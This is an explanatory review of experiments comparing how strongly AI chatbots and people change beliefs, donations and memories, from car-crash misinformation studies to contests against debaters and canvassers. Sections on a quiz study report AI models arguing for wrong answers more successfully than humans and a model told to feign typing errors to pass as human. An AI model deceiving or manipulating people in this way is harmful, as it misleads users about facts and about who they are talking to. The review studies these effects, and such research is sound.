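# Does generative AI influence human beliefs and memories more strongly than people do?

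## Persuasion, suggestion and how researchers measure them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that converses in ordinary language. A chatbot can argue, ask questions and answer objections, so it can influence the person it is talking to, much as a salesman, a campaigner or a police interviewer can. Psychologists and political scientists can test by experiment whether its influence is stronger than a person's.

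This question is partly about belief, and whether talking to an AI changes what people think about a tax or a vaccine more than talking to a person would. It is also about memory, and whether an AI's questions and remarks distort what people recall of things they saw or lived through. An answer about belief does not settle the question about memory, or vice versa. People who change their minds about a tax can often name the argument that persuaded them, but they usually don't notice when their memory of an event has changed. Researchers track beliefs on a scale of agreement and check memories against what happened.

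### Three kinds of influence

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action by giving reasons or appeals that the person can recognise as such. For example, a woman who wants a cycle lane on her street might persuade a neighbour by listing its benefits. She is the persuader and the neighbour is the recipient. Her reasons need not be good or even true.

Suggestion means changing what someone believes or remembers through a cue rather than an argument. For example, two friends are discussing a quarrel that happened at a party, and one asks, "Was he already shouting when you came in?" The other didn't notice any shouting at the time but may remember some a month later.

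Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about its limits. One workable definition is influence that works by deceiving people or by exploiting a weakness such as fear or haste. A shop manipulates its customers when its website shows a countdown clock for an offer that never ends. Because the term describes how influence works, whatever it changes, manipulation overlaps with both persuasion and suggestion. The woman with the cycle lane would be manipulating her neighbour if she invented the accident figures. An opinion scale would record the neighbour's change of mind the same way whether or not the figures were real.

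### The misinformation effect

The best-known experiments on suggestion used films of car crashes. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short clips of crashes and gave them a questionnaire after each. Some students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?", and others read it with a different verb in place of "hit". The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speeds made little difference to the estimates. Four of the clips showed crashes staged at 20 to 40 miles per hour, and the average estimates for all four fell between 36 and 40.

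A higher estimate does not prove that a memory has changed, because a student hesitating between 30 and 40 may simply choose based on the verb. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to address this problem. They showed 150 students a film of a four-second crash. Fifty then read the "smashed" question, fifty read the "hit" question, and fifty read no question about speed. A week later, all of them were asked, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film had shown none, but sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group that had read no speed question. Compared with this unprompted baseline, "smashed" added about ten false reports in fifty and "hit" added one. The students read the questions on paper, so the experiment measured the effect of wording, not of a live interviewer.

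The finding about speed has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested it on 1,204 people and found no overall effect of the verb on speed estimates, even between "smashed" and "contacted". Earlier attempts by other researchers had given mixed results. Holmes and colleagues did not repeat the broken-glass test, and the wider evidence that suggestion alters memory does not depend on one verb. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, describe many hundreds of later studies in which people remembered a yield sign instead of a stop sign, or a brown jacket instead of a green one.

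Misleading information that people encounter after an event tends to enter their memory of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O’Mahony and Greene, 2024) describes the usual three-stage experiment. Participants witness an event, receive false information about some of its details, and then try to recall the original. Researchers compare how well participants remember the details they were misled about with how well they remember the others. Misleading information distorts memory more when people encounter it after a long delay or several times.

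### Why the false detail gets in

Loftus and Palmer thought that what people perceive during an event and what they learn afterwards merge over time, until people can't tell which source a detail came from. In the strongest version of this idea, called overwriting, the new detail erases the original from memory.

A rival account holds that memories of the stop sign and the yield sign both survive, and that the person retrieves the wrong one when asked. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* cites memory tests in which the original detail was still accessible. It also cites Shao and colleagues, who found separate traces of the event and the later misinformation in the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory.

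If both memory traces coexist, one explanation for why people pick the wrong one is an error in source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from. In an example from Brassil and colleagues, a thief carries a spanner, a witness later reads an account that mentions a screwdriver, and the witness then remembers having seen the screwdriver. The witness has mistaken a memory of something read for a memory of something seen. In other cases, the witness may never have noticed the tool, so there is no original memory to overwrite or confuse, and the false detail fills the gap.

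Warnings offer a partial test of these accounts. Loftus and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Blank and Launay, which pooled earlier experiments and found that telling people afterwards that they had encountered false information cut the effect by nearly half. The results ranged from no reduction in some experiments to complete removal of the effect in others. A warning can hardly restore a detail that no longer exists, so this is evidence that overwriting does not explain the whole effect. The evidence is not decisive, because a warned witness may just reject the suspect detail and guess.

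### How often human suggestion succeeds

In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) tested whether suggestion could plant a memory of an entire event, rather than a small error such as a wrong jacket colour. They recruited 24 people and asked a close relative of each for three true stories from the participant's childhood. The researchers added an invented story in which the participant, at about the age of five, got lost in a shopping mall or large store, cried, and returned to the family with an elderly woman's help. The relative supplied realistic details, such as where the family used to shop, and confirmed that no such event had happened. Participants wrote down what they remembered of all four stories and then had two interviews, one to two weeks apart.

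By the end, six of the 24 participants claimed to remember the invented event fully or in part. In the second interview, those who accepted the story rated its clarity at 3.6 out of 10 on average, against 6.3 for their true memories. When the researchers revealed that one story was false, 19 of the 24 correctly identified it. Loftus and Pickrell called their result an "existence proof" and made no claim about how many people in general would form such false memories.

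Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) later tried to estimate that in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*. They had independent raters score 423 memory reports from those studies by one set of criteria, and classed 30.4% as false memories. A further 23% of participants accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not seem to remember it. The false memory rate was 46.1% where interviewers worked in personal details, such as the name of a real teacher, and got participants to imagine the scene without showing them a doctored photograph of it. In the other conditions it was 26.3%. The two sets of conditions came largely from different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

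Researchers have long disputed how to score such reports. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, reviewed the same kind of experiment and concluded that 47% of participants had some recollection of the false event but only 15% had what raters would call a full memory. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher than 15%. They also argued that false memories grow richer with each further interview, so an experiment of two or three sessions can't set an upper limit.

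Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the mall study's procedure with a larger sample of 123 people in Ireland and coded 35% of them as having a false memory. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, point out that only 14% of the participants themselves said they remembered the event, although another 52% believed it had happened. Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, reexamined the transcripts and found that 20% of the people coded as having a full false memory did not recall being lost at all, and neither did 58% of those coded as having a partial one. Some participants also seemed to be describing a real time when they got lost. Drouin and colleagues say that, on this reading, the true rate might be as low as 4%. Defenders of the original coding reply that real memories are patchy too, and that people build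 false ones partly from true fragments.

So one experiment has yielded rates of 35%, 14% and perhaps 4%, depending on how it was scored. If a chatbot's success rate is compared with a published human rate that was scored differently, the scoring alone could produce a large difference.

The 30% figure also comes from a particular task, in which researchers try to plant a memory of a whole childhood event over a week or more, with a relative's apparent backing. Brassil and colleagues note that people who are prone to one kind of false memory are barely more prone to another, and they think each kind has different mechanisms. An experiment in which a chatbot asks misleading questions of someone who has just watched a video has much more in common with the car-crash film studies than with the mall study.

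### Measuring a change of belief

Persuasion studies rarely have a true answer to check responses against, so researchers measure how much opinions change. Participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the persuasion attempt. Ratings can also change for other reasons, because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and a pleasant chat may leave them more agreeable about everything. Researchers therefore assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups start out alike on average, and give one group an active control, which is a conversation of similar length on an unrelated topic. They calculate the effect of the persuasion by subtracting the control group's change from the persuaded group's change.

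Suppose that 300 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars". A hundred then discuss it with an AI that argues in favour, a hundred discuss it with a person who does the same, and a hundred chat with the AI about films.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Change beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for closure | 41 | 53 | +12 | 10 |
| Person argues for closure | 42 | 51 | +9 | 7 |
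| AI chats about films | 42 | 44 | +2 | – |

The last column gives the point shift. A shift of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 40 and the rest did not move. Papers often call these units percentage points, which misleads some readers into thinking that 10% of people changed sides.

In this example, the AI's 3-point lead over the person may be luck. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), the margin of error on the difference between any two groups of a hundred is about 5.5 points. The AI's 10 points and the person's 7 both exceed that margin, so both persuaded people, but the 3-point gap is too small to show which was more persuasive. With a thousand people in each group, the margin would drop below 2 points, and the same gap would count as evidence that the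 AI was more persuasive. A study can therefore be large enough to show that AI persuades but far too small to show that it persuades better than people do. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation and apply a small correction. The result, called Hedges' g, is about 0.15 here.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that AI influences people more strongly than humans do, a study needs a human comparison group, meaning participants who receive the same influence attempt from a person. Without this group, shown in the middle row of the table, the invented experiment would show only that the AI had more influence than a chat about films. A leaflet or printed questionnaire can't replace the group because, although people write them, they aren't interactive. A chatbot may have more influence than either simply because it holds a conversation,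 not because it is an AI.

The AI and the person must also have the same task. Persuasion studies need to use the same statement, medium, kind of recipient and outcome scale for both. Memory studies need the same misleading details, the same delay before the test, and raters who do not know which reports followed a conversation with the AI. Some design choices cannot be neutral, such as whether to give the AI and the person equal time or equal length. An AI writes faster than anyone can type, so it produces more words in the same time, but requiring equal length removes an advantage it would have outside the laboratory. Equal length is therefore better for comparing the quality of their arguments, and equal time for comparing how much influence they would have in practice.

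Incentives are easier to overlook. A model instructed to persuade will argue as persistently in its thousandth conversation as in its first, while a volunteer on a flat fee has little reason to try hard unless the researchers pay a bonus for each mind changed. Skill matters too, and the memory studies show how much results can depend on the choice of human. Scoboria and colleagues report rates of false recall from 0% to 65% across published studies of healthy young adults. In the study that found 0%, the interviewer was a sibling without a researcher's training, and few people would find the invented event plausible. A chatbot could easily outdo that sibling and still fall short of the interviewers in the mall study, who stayed friendly, kept pressing for details, and asked people to try to remember more at home.

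## The case that AI persuades better than skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found AI more persuasive than both world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, who were offered large cash prizes. This is a stronger test of AI against skilled people than a comparison with untrained volunteers on a flat fee. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 recipients and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so they could not quietly pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Three of the experiments measured political opinions, and the fourth measured gifts to charity.

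### How the contests worked

Recipients signed up through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and earned about £12 an hour. In the three political experiments, each recipient first rated a policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged into one score. Software then immediately assigned the recipient at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in at that moment, or an active control, which was a conversation with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards the recipient rated the proposal again.

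The ten proposals were all about UK policy, and each stated a drawback, so recipients saw the main objection before the persuader wrote anything. One proposal was to raise the state pension age, even though more people in demanding jobs would then have to work into their late sixties. Others concerned the monarchy, immigration, assisted suicide, a social media ban for under-16s and the return of the Parthenon Marbles.

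The persuader and recipient took strict turns typing messages to each other. The recipient could leave after the second turn, and the software allowed no more than ten turns. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell recipients whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also did not ask recipients to guess, because most people took part several times and the question might have affected their later conversations.

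The AI persuaders were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and older ChatGPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. In the political experiments, all six had instructions to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

### The people AI faced

The weakest opponents, who served as a baseline, were 132 Prolific workers representative of the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, with an extra £10 for the best tenth, and had no practice or advance notice of the issues. They resemble the human comparison groups in much of the earlier research.

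To find better persuaders, the researchers held a tournament on the same platform before the first experiment. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive in each round advanced to the next. The researchers invited about the top tenth to compete against AI, and 87 took part. They had four days' notice and earned £24 an hour. The best four would win £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Everyone also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8, which increased with their effectiveness relative to AI's. The tournament had given them about 13 conversations of practice, but their only feedback was whether they had advanced.

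The 56 elite debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, eleven were continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. The researchers let them choose the ten proposals by discussion and vote, so every human group argued for positions that expert debaters expected to argue well. The debaters had three weeks' notice and spent about eight hours each on research. They were paid £30 an hour, including for that research, and held around five practice conversations with real recipients. On top of the same prizes, they earned about £8.50 a conversation in bonuses, or £159 each in total.

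Debaters train to win over judges, so the researchers also wanted people who change minds for a living. For the third experiment, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 career conversations. Canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same four prizes, with no bonus for each conversation. They had more experience than the debaters but much less preparation, because they had no paid research time or practice conversations, although they received the proposals a week ahead.

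### How far AI led

AI moved recipients about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Every human group also changed minds, but by less.

| Human persuaders | Their point shift | AI's lead over them | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
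| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

With roughly a thousand conversations for each human group, the confidence interval puts a margin of error of about 1.5 points around each lead. Even the smallest lead is three times that margin, so luck is a poor explanation for AI's advantage. The differences among the skilled human groups are less certain because their margins of error overlap. Online workers who had come through a tournament did about as well as professionals with experience of thousands of conversations.

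The debaters moved recipients almost twice as far as random laypeople did. AI was nearly three times as persuasive as the laypeople but about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters, which supports the warning that a study's result depends heavily on which humans it recruits.

Hackenburg and colleagues then brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, review how far each of their own past conversations had moved the recipient, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then faced new recipients on the same issues. They shifted recipients by 9.7 points, the most of any human group, but the 1.0-point improvement on their earlier performance was within the margin of error. An analysis combining the two experiments put AI's lead at 6.0 points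 before coaching and 4.1 points after it (confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7). The debaters matched the AI only when it had to write as briefly and as slowly as they did.

AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was also ahead in nearly all the groups the researchers examined, which were defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. It was 8.7 points for a recipient a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for one three-quarters of the way up. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise only 10 points. Still, AI's lead did not come only from people who already agreed with the proposal. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

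Averages could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters had one estimate from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the estimate for AI. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same analysis.

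This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the first experiment, a debater held about 18 conversations and a random layperson about eight. If the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 18 has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is far too wide to measure one person's talent. The statistical model compensates by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, which would make an exceptional persuader look much more ordinary than they were. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if every persuader were exactly as good as AI. So there is no sign of a human who beat AI, and the model puts the chance that a new recruit from any of the groups would do so at under one in a thousand. That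 figure assumes that talent follows a bell curve, though, and a sample of 275 is too small to reveal much about the one persuader in ten thousand.

Drop-outs could also have distorted the comparison. In the first two experiments, about one recipient in twenty left before giving a final rating, and fewer left conversations with AI than with humans. If the people who left a human persuader differed from those who stayed, the two sets of final ratings would not be comparable. The researchers recalculated AI's lead under pessimistic assumptions about the missing recipients, and AI still led.

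### Money for charity

People do not always act on the opinions they report on a slider. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information, at which AI excels, were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their views. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Recipients talked with AI or a canvasser for a median of ten minutes and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

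The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the 18 human canvassers. AppcoUK, the firm that supplied them, had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

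Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised 10.8 pence more of each £1 bonus than the canvassers did (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI, and those who gave also gave more.

The paper's summary describes AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, because participants gave 17.2 pence more than the control group after talking to AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. This ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. The canvassers' effect could have been anything from zero to 12.8 pence, so AI might have been many times as effective as they were or less than one and a half times as effective. The difference in pence is reliable, though, and AI achieved it at a task and for a cause that the canvassers knew well.

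### Leading people to right and wrong answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether AI is better than people at convincing someone of a falsehood. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In February 2025, they recruited 1,242 people in the United States and assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to take the quiz. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a text chat, half with a human persuader and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

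Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as which civilisation had no writing, the Incas or the "Shiamesh". A third kind asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might or might not help. They had two to three minutes for each question.

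Persuaders and quiz takers each received £5 for taking part. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 persuaders earned another £10, as did the most accurate quiz takers. Believing a false argument therefore lowered a quiz taker's chance of a bonus, whereas changing one's mind about the monarchy carries no such penalty.

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. The difference is 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). These totals include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. Persuaders argued for the right and the wrong answer about equally often, so one with no influence would have scored about 50%. It is therefore fairer to credit Claude with adding about 17 points and the humans with adding about 10.

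| | Claude | Human persuaders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. That figure fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. It rose to 78.0% when a human argued for the right answer and to 82.4% when Claude did.

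Some of this can be explained by how easy the questions were. When most people already know the right answer, a persuader has little room to improve accuracy and much more room to reduce it. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the twelve easiest questions, and Claude's lead in truthful persuasion shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Its lead in deceptive persuasion, the more worrying result, stayed at nearly 10 points.

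Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. A quiz of only one or two questions would therefore have made AI look better. The human persuaders' success rate stayed level, and nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who saw through one of Claude's false arguments became less willing to follow it afterwards, while those who saw through a human's false argument followed that human as much as before.

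A second study replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model of the same period, and found less difference between the model and people. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time on the same kinds of question, a gap that could be due to chance. DeepSeek did no better than people at truthful persuasion but beat them at deception, by 34.7% to 28.2%. The researchers reused the human persuaders' scores from the first study, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person, and differences between the two groups may account for some of the result. The first study is better evidence, but it shows only that one model beat people who had a modest incentive to persuade. In early 2025, it was less clear that another model would have done the same than the later experiments with debaters might suggest.

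### Was the contest fair to the humans?

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, accepts that AI beat the experts in these experiments but calls the set-ups "quite contrived". The criticism has some force, partly because the canvassers and debaters had to type, while AI produced long replies almost instantly. A canvasser who has held 10,000 conversations has probably held most of them aloud, and debaters are also used to speaking.

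The software also slowed the humans by blocking copying and pasting and by not letting them start typing until the recipient had replied. A debater who had spent eight hours collecting facts therefore could not paste in a prepared paragraph, as a campaign worker answering messages might. Hackenburg and colleagues say they blocked pasting to stop anyone from passing off AI-generated text as their own, and they concede that it may have slowed people down. The precaution was reasonable, because pasted chatbot answers would have undermined the comparison between humans and AI. However, debaters with a stock of paragraphs they had written in advance might have done better, and nobody in these experiments had one.

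Preparation mostly favored the debaters, who chose the issues, had weeks to study them and returned for coaching. The AI did have one advantage at the start, a strategy that researchers had already found to work, while human persuaders received no feedback on how persuasive they were until the coaching sessions. But AI still led by 4.1 points after those sessions showed the debaters its instructions and their own results. The researchers also checked for fatigue and found no decline in how well people persuaded over consecutive conversations.

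Recipients could also often tell they were talking to an AI without being told. In the quiz experiment, Claude had instructions to write casually and make occasional typing errors, but 91% of its partners who gave an answer correctly identified it as an AI. Many of the recipients who debated UK policy with an AI must have suspected it when several paragraphs arrived at once. This would make the comparison with human persuaders unfair if people are more easily persuaded by anything they believe is an AI. The quiz offers a small test of that, because about half the people with a human partner wrongly believed it was an AI. They followed their partner's advice no more and no less than those who knew it was a person.

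The objection that text deprives people of their voice and face is harder to dismiss, because someone sitting across a table can show concern, notice a hesitation and make it awkward to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people may be more persuasive in speech or in person, but add that they might also be less so. They cite two studies that suggest any advantage may be small. Wittenberg, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found in 2021 that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text. In 2025 Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat reported a field experiment in which people discussed a political issue over video. Listening attentively and without judgement, which many canvassers consider central to their work, did not make those conversations more persuasive.

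Both findings are relevant, but neither settles the question. One tested video messages rather than conversations. The listening study compared two ways of talking on video, so it can't show how talking on video compares with typing. In the charity experiment, recipients rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but the canvassers could communicate only by text. A fair spoken comparison would also have to give the AI a voice, and it could talk no faster than people can listen, which would remove much of its speed advantage.

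The experiments matched people at random, so every human persuader was also a stranger to the recipient. Much of the persuasion in people's lives comes from a spouse, a colleague or a family doctor, who knows what matters to them and has earned some trust. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders like these. Their result applies most directly to campaigners, fundraisers and salespeople, who normally approach strangers.

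Finally, very little depended on the outcome. The quiz takers were risking a £10 bonus on questions that few people care about, and Liu and colleagues note that changing one's mind about such things has almost no social consequences. Linch argues that the charity experiment substantially overstates its results, because the canvassers asked for fractions of a pound and we may learn little about real giving from such small decisions. The researchers describe the donation as low-stakes and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or regular gifts. Save the Children's donors gave AppcoUK's canvassers an average of about £36.50 each. People who would give 20 pence of a bonus they had just received might want much more than facts, or much less conversation, before giving that much of their own money.

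## The case that AI and people persuade about equally well

Some researchers argue that AI is more persuasive than people only with particular models, topics or formats. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments older than the contests with debaters and canvassers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between people and large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

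### Putting the studies on one scale

The seven studies measured persuasion in different units. Some used a scale from 0 to 100, others used a five-point scale, and the quiz experiment with Claude counted how often people followed advice. To average such results, researchers convert each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

Suppose that 40 people discuss a policy with an AI and 40 others discuss it with a person. The AI's group moves 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 22, and the person's group moves 6 points, with a standard deviation of 18. The calculation has three steps:

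1. Pool the standard deviations. The groups are the same size, so this means averaging the squares (484 and 324) and taking the square root, which gives 20.1.
2. Divide the 3-point gap by 20.1, which gives 0.149.
3. Multiply by the small-sample correction, 1 − 3/(4 × 78 − 1), or 0.990, where 78 is the number of people minus two. The result is a g of 0.148.

On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, a lead of 0.15 points would give almost the same g. This is a small effect. If the changes follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI's group will have moved further than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time.

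The value of g also depends on which standard deviation researchers use. Final opinions usually vary more from person to person than changes in opinion do. If final opinions had a standard deviation of 30, the same 3-point gap would give a g of only 0.10. Two studies with different values of g may therefore have found the same gap.

### An average close to zero

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for papers up to 22 May 2025 that directly compared AI with human persuaders. Of the 112 papers they found, seven met their criteria and provided 12 estimates of the difference in persuasiveness. The average was a g of 0.02 in AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. The p-value was .530, meaning that if AI and people were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap at least this large 53% of the time. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, the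 interval runs from AI being about 1 point behind to about 2 points ahead. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and gave a similar average of 0.01.

An average near zero can combine studies in which AI was more persuasive than people with studies in which it was less persuasive. If AI led by 0.30 in six studies and trailed by 0.26 in six others, the average would be 0.02, although no study had found a difference close to that. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI would have led by 6 points in half the studies and trailed by about 5 points in the other half.

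The real results vary less than this, but Hölbling and colleagues calculated that chance would not explain 76% of the variation among the estimates. Their figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so the true effect in a new study of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 (AI 4 points behind) to 0.25 (AI 5 points ahead). By the same conversion, AI's later 4.6-point lead over elite debaters would be a g of 0.23, just inside that range, and its 8.2-point lead over random laypeople would be 0.41, well outside it.

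Small studies also tended to show a larger AI advantage than big ones. This can happen when small studies with unexciting results go unpublished, which would make the average too favourable to AI, but a standard estimate of the number of missing results was zero. Hölbling and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to one small experiment in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents. They also recalculated the average without each study in turn, and it never became statistically significant.

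### What twelve estimates can't explain

To find out why the results varied, Hölbling and colleagues examined the AI model, the topic, and whether recipients read a single message or had a conversation. None of these made a significant difference by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, AI seemed to do much better in conversation than in single messages, by 0.49, and better on health than on politics, by 0.22.

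These figures are much less informative than they look. The researchers sorted the models into three groups (GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude), the topics into three and the formats into two, and the seven studies each cover a different one of the 18 possible combinations. The combined analysis estimates six numbers, a baseline and five differences, from these seven studies, so it would have fitted them closely almost regardless of their results.

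Some of its results are also hard to believe. The baseline estimate is a lead of 0.44 for AI when GPT-4 discusses health in a live conversation, but none of the seven studies tested that combination. In the analysis, GPT-3 also comes out as more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4. Every GPT-3 study used single messages and every Claude study used conversation, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn of overfitting, or mistaking the quirks of a small data set for a general pattern.

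### An earlier and larger review

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. They found that AI was as persuasive as people overall. It was less effective at changing intentions, but its effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour did not differ significantly from those of people.

This review is much larger, but it provides little evidence about today's chatbots. Huang and Wang published it less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the experiments must have used older technology. The "AI agents" in them included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors.

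Some research of this type may not use any text written by AI. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang reviewed 30 experiments on news "purportedly written by machines" and found that people considered it slightly less credible. Researchers can run such an experiment by giving everyone the same article and telling half of them that a machine wrote it. This tests how people react to the label, but not whether an AI writes better arguments than a person.

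### Single written messages

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) compared messages written by AI and by people. In late 2022, they asked GPT-3 and people recruited online to write about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places. They offered $100 to the person who wrote the most persuasive message. Participants each rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message. A second experiment used GPT-3.5 and a proposed ban on assault weapons.

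| Policy | Point shift from AI messages | Point shift from human messages | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |

These intervals are narrow enough to rule out an AI lead of more than about 2 points. That is good evidence that AI and people persuade about equally well, though only for early models and ordinary people writing short texts. Readers thought the AI's messages came from someone better informed, more logical and less angry, while the human messages seemed to contain more vivid storytelling. Only about one in twenty readers of the AI's messages suspected that an AI had written them.

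Professional writers might have done better than people recruited online. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore had eight American political consultants write 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three issues. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length, and 4,955 people took part in the experiment.

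| Message | GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points |
|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 6.3 |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the consultants on two of the three right-wing positions. It also led on deportations, but that lead might not be significant under a stricter test. There was no significant difference on the left-wing positions. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for positions they opposed. Their right-wing messages were about as long as their left-wing ones, but length is a poor measure of effort or conviction. The left-wing positions are therefore the fairest comparison. But each side of an issue had only three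 human messages, so one weak message could have changed the result even there. Consultants also often work in teams and may spend weeks on a text.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested single messages from 24 language models on 25,982 American adults in spring 2024. Again, no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers. The larger models did better than the smallest ones, but the gains from added size soon diminished.

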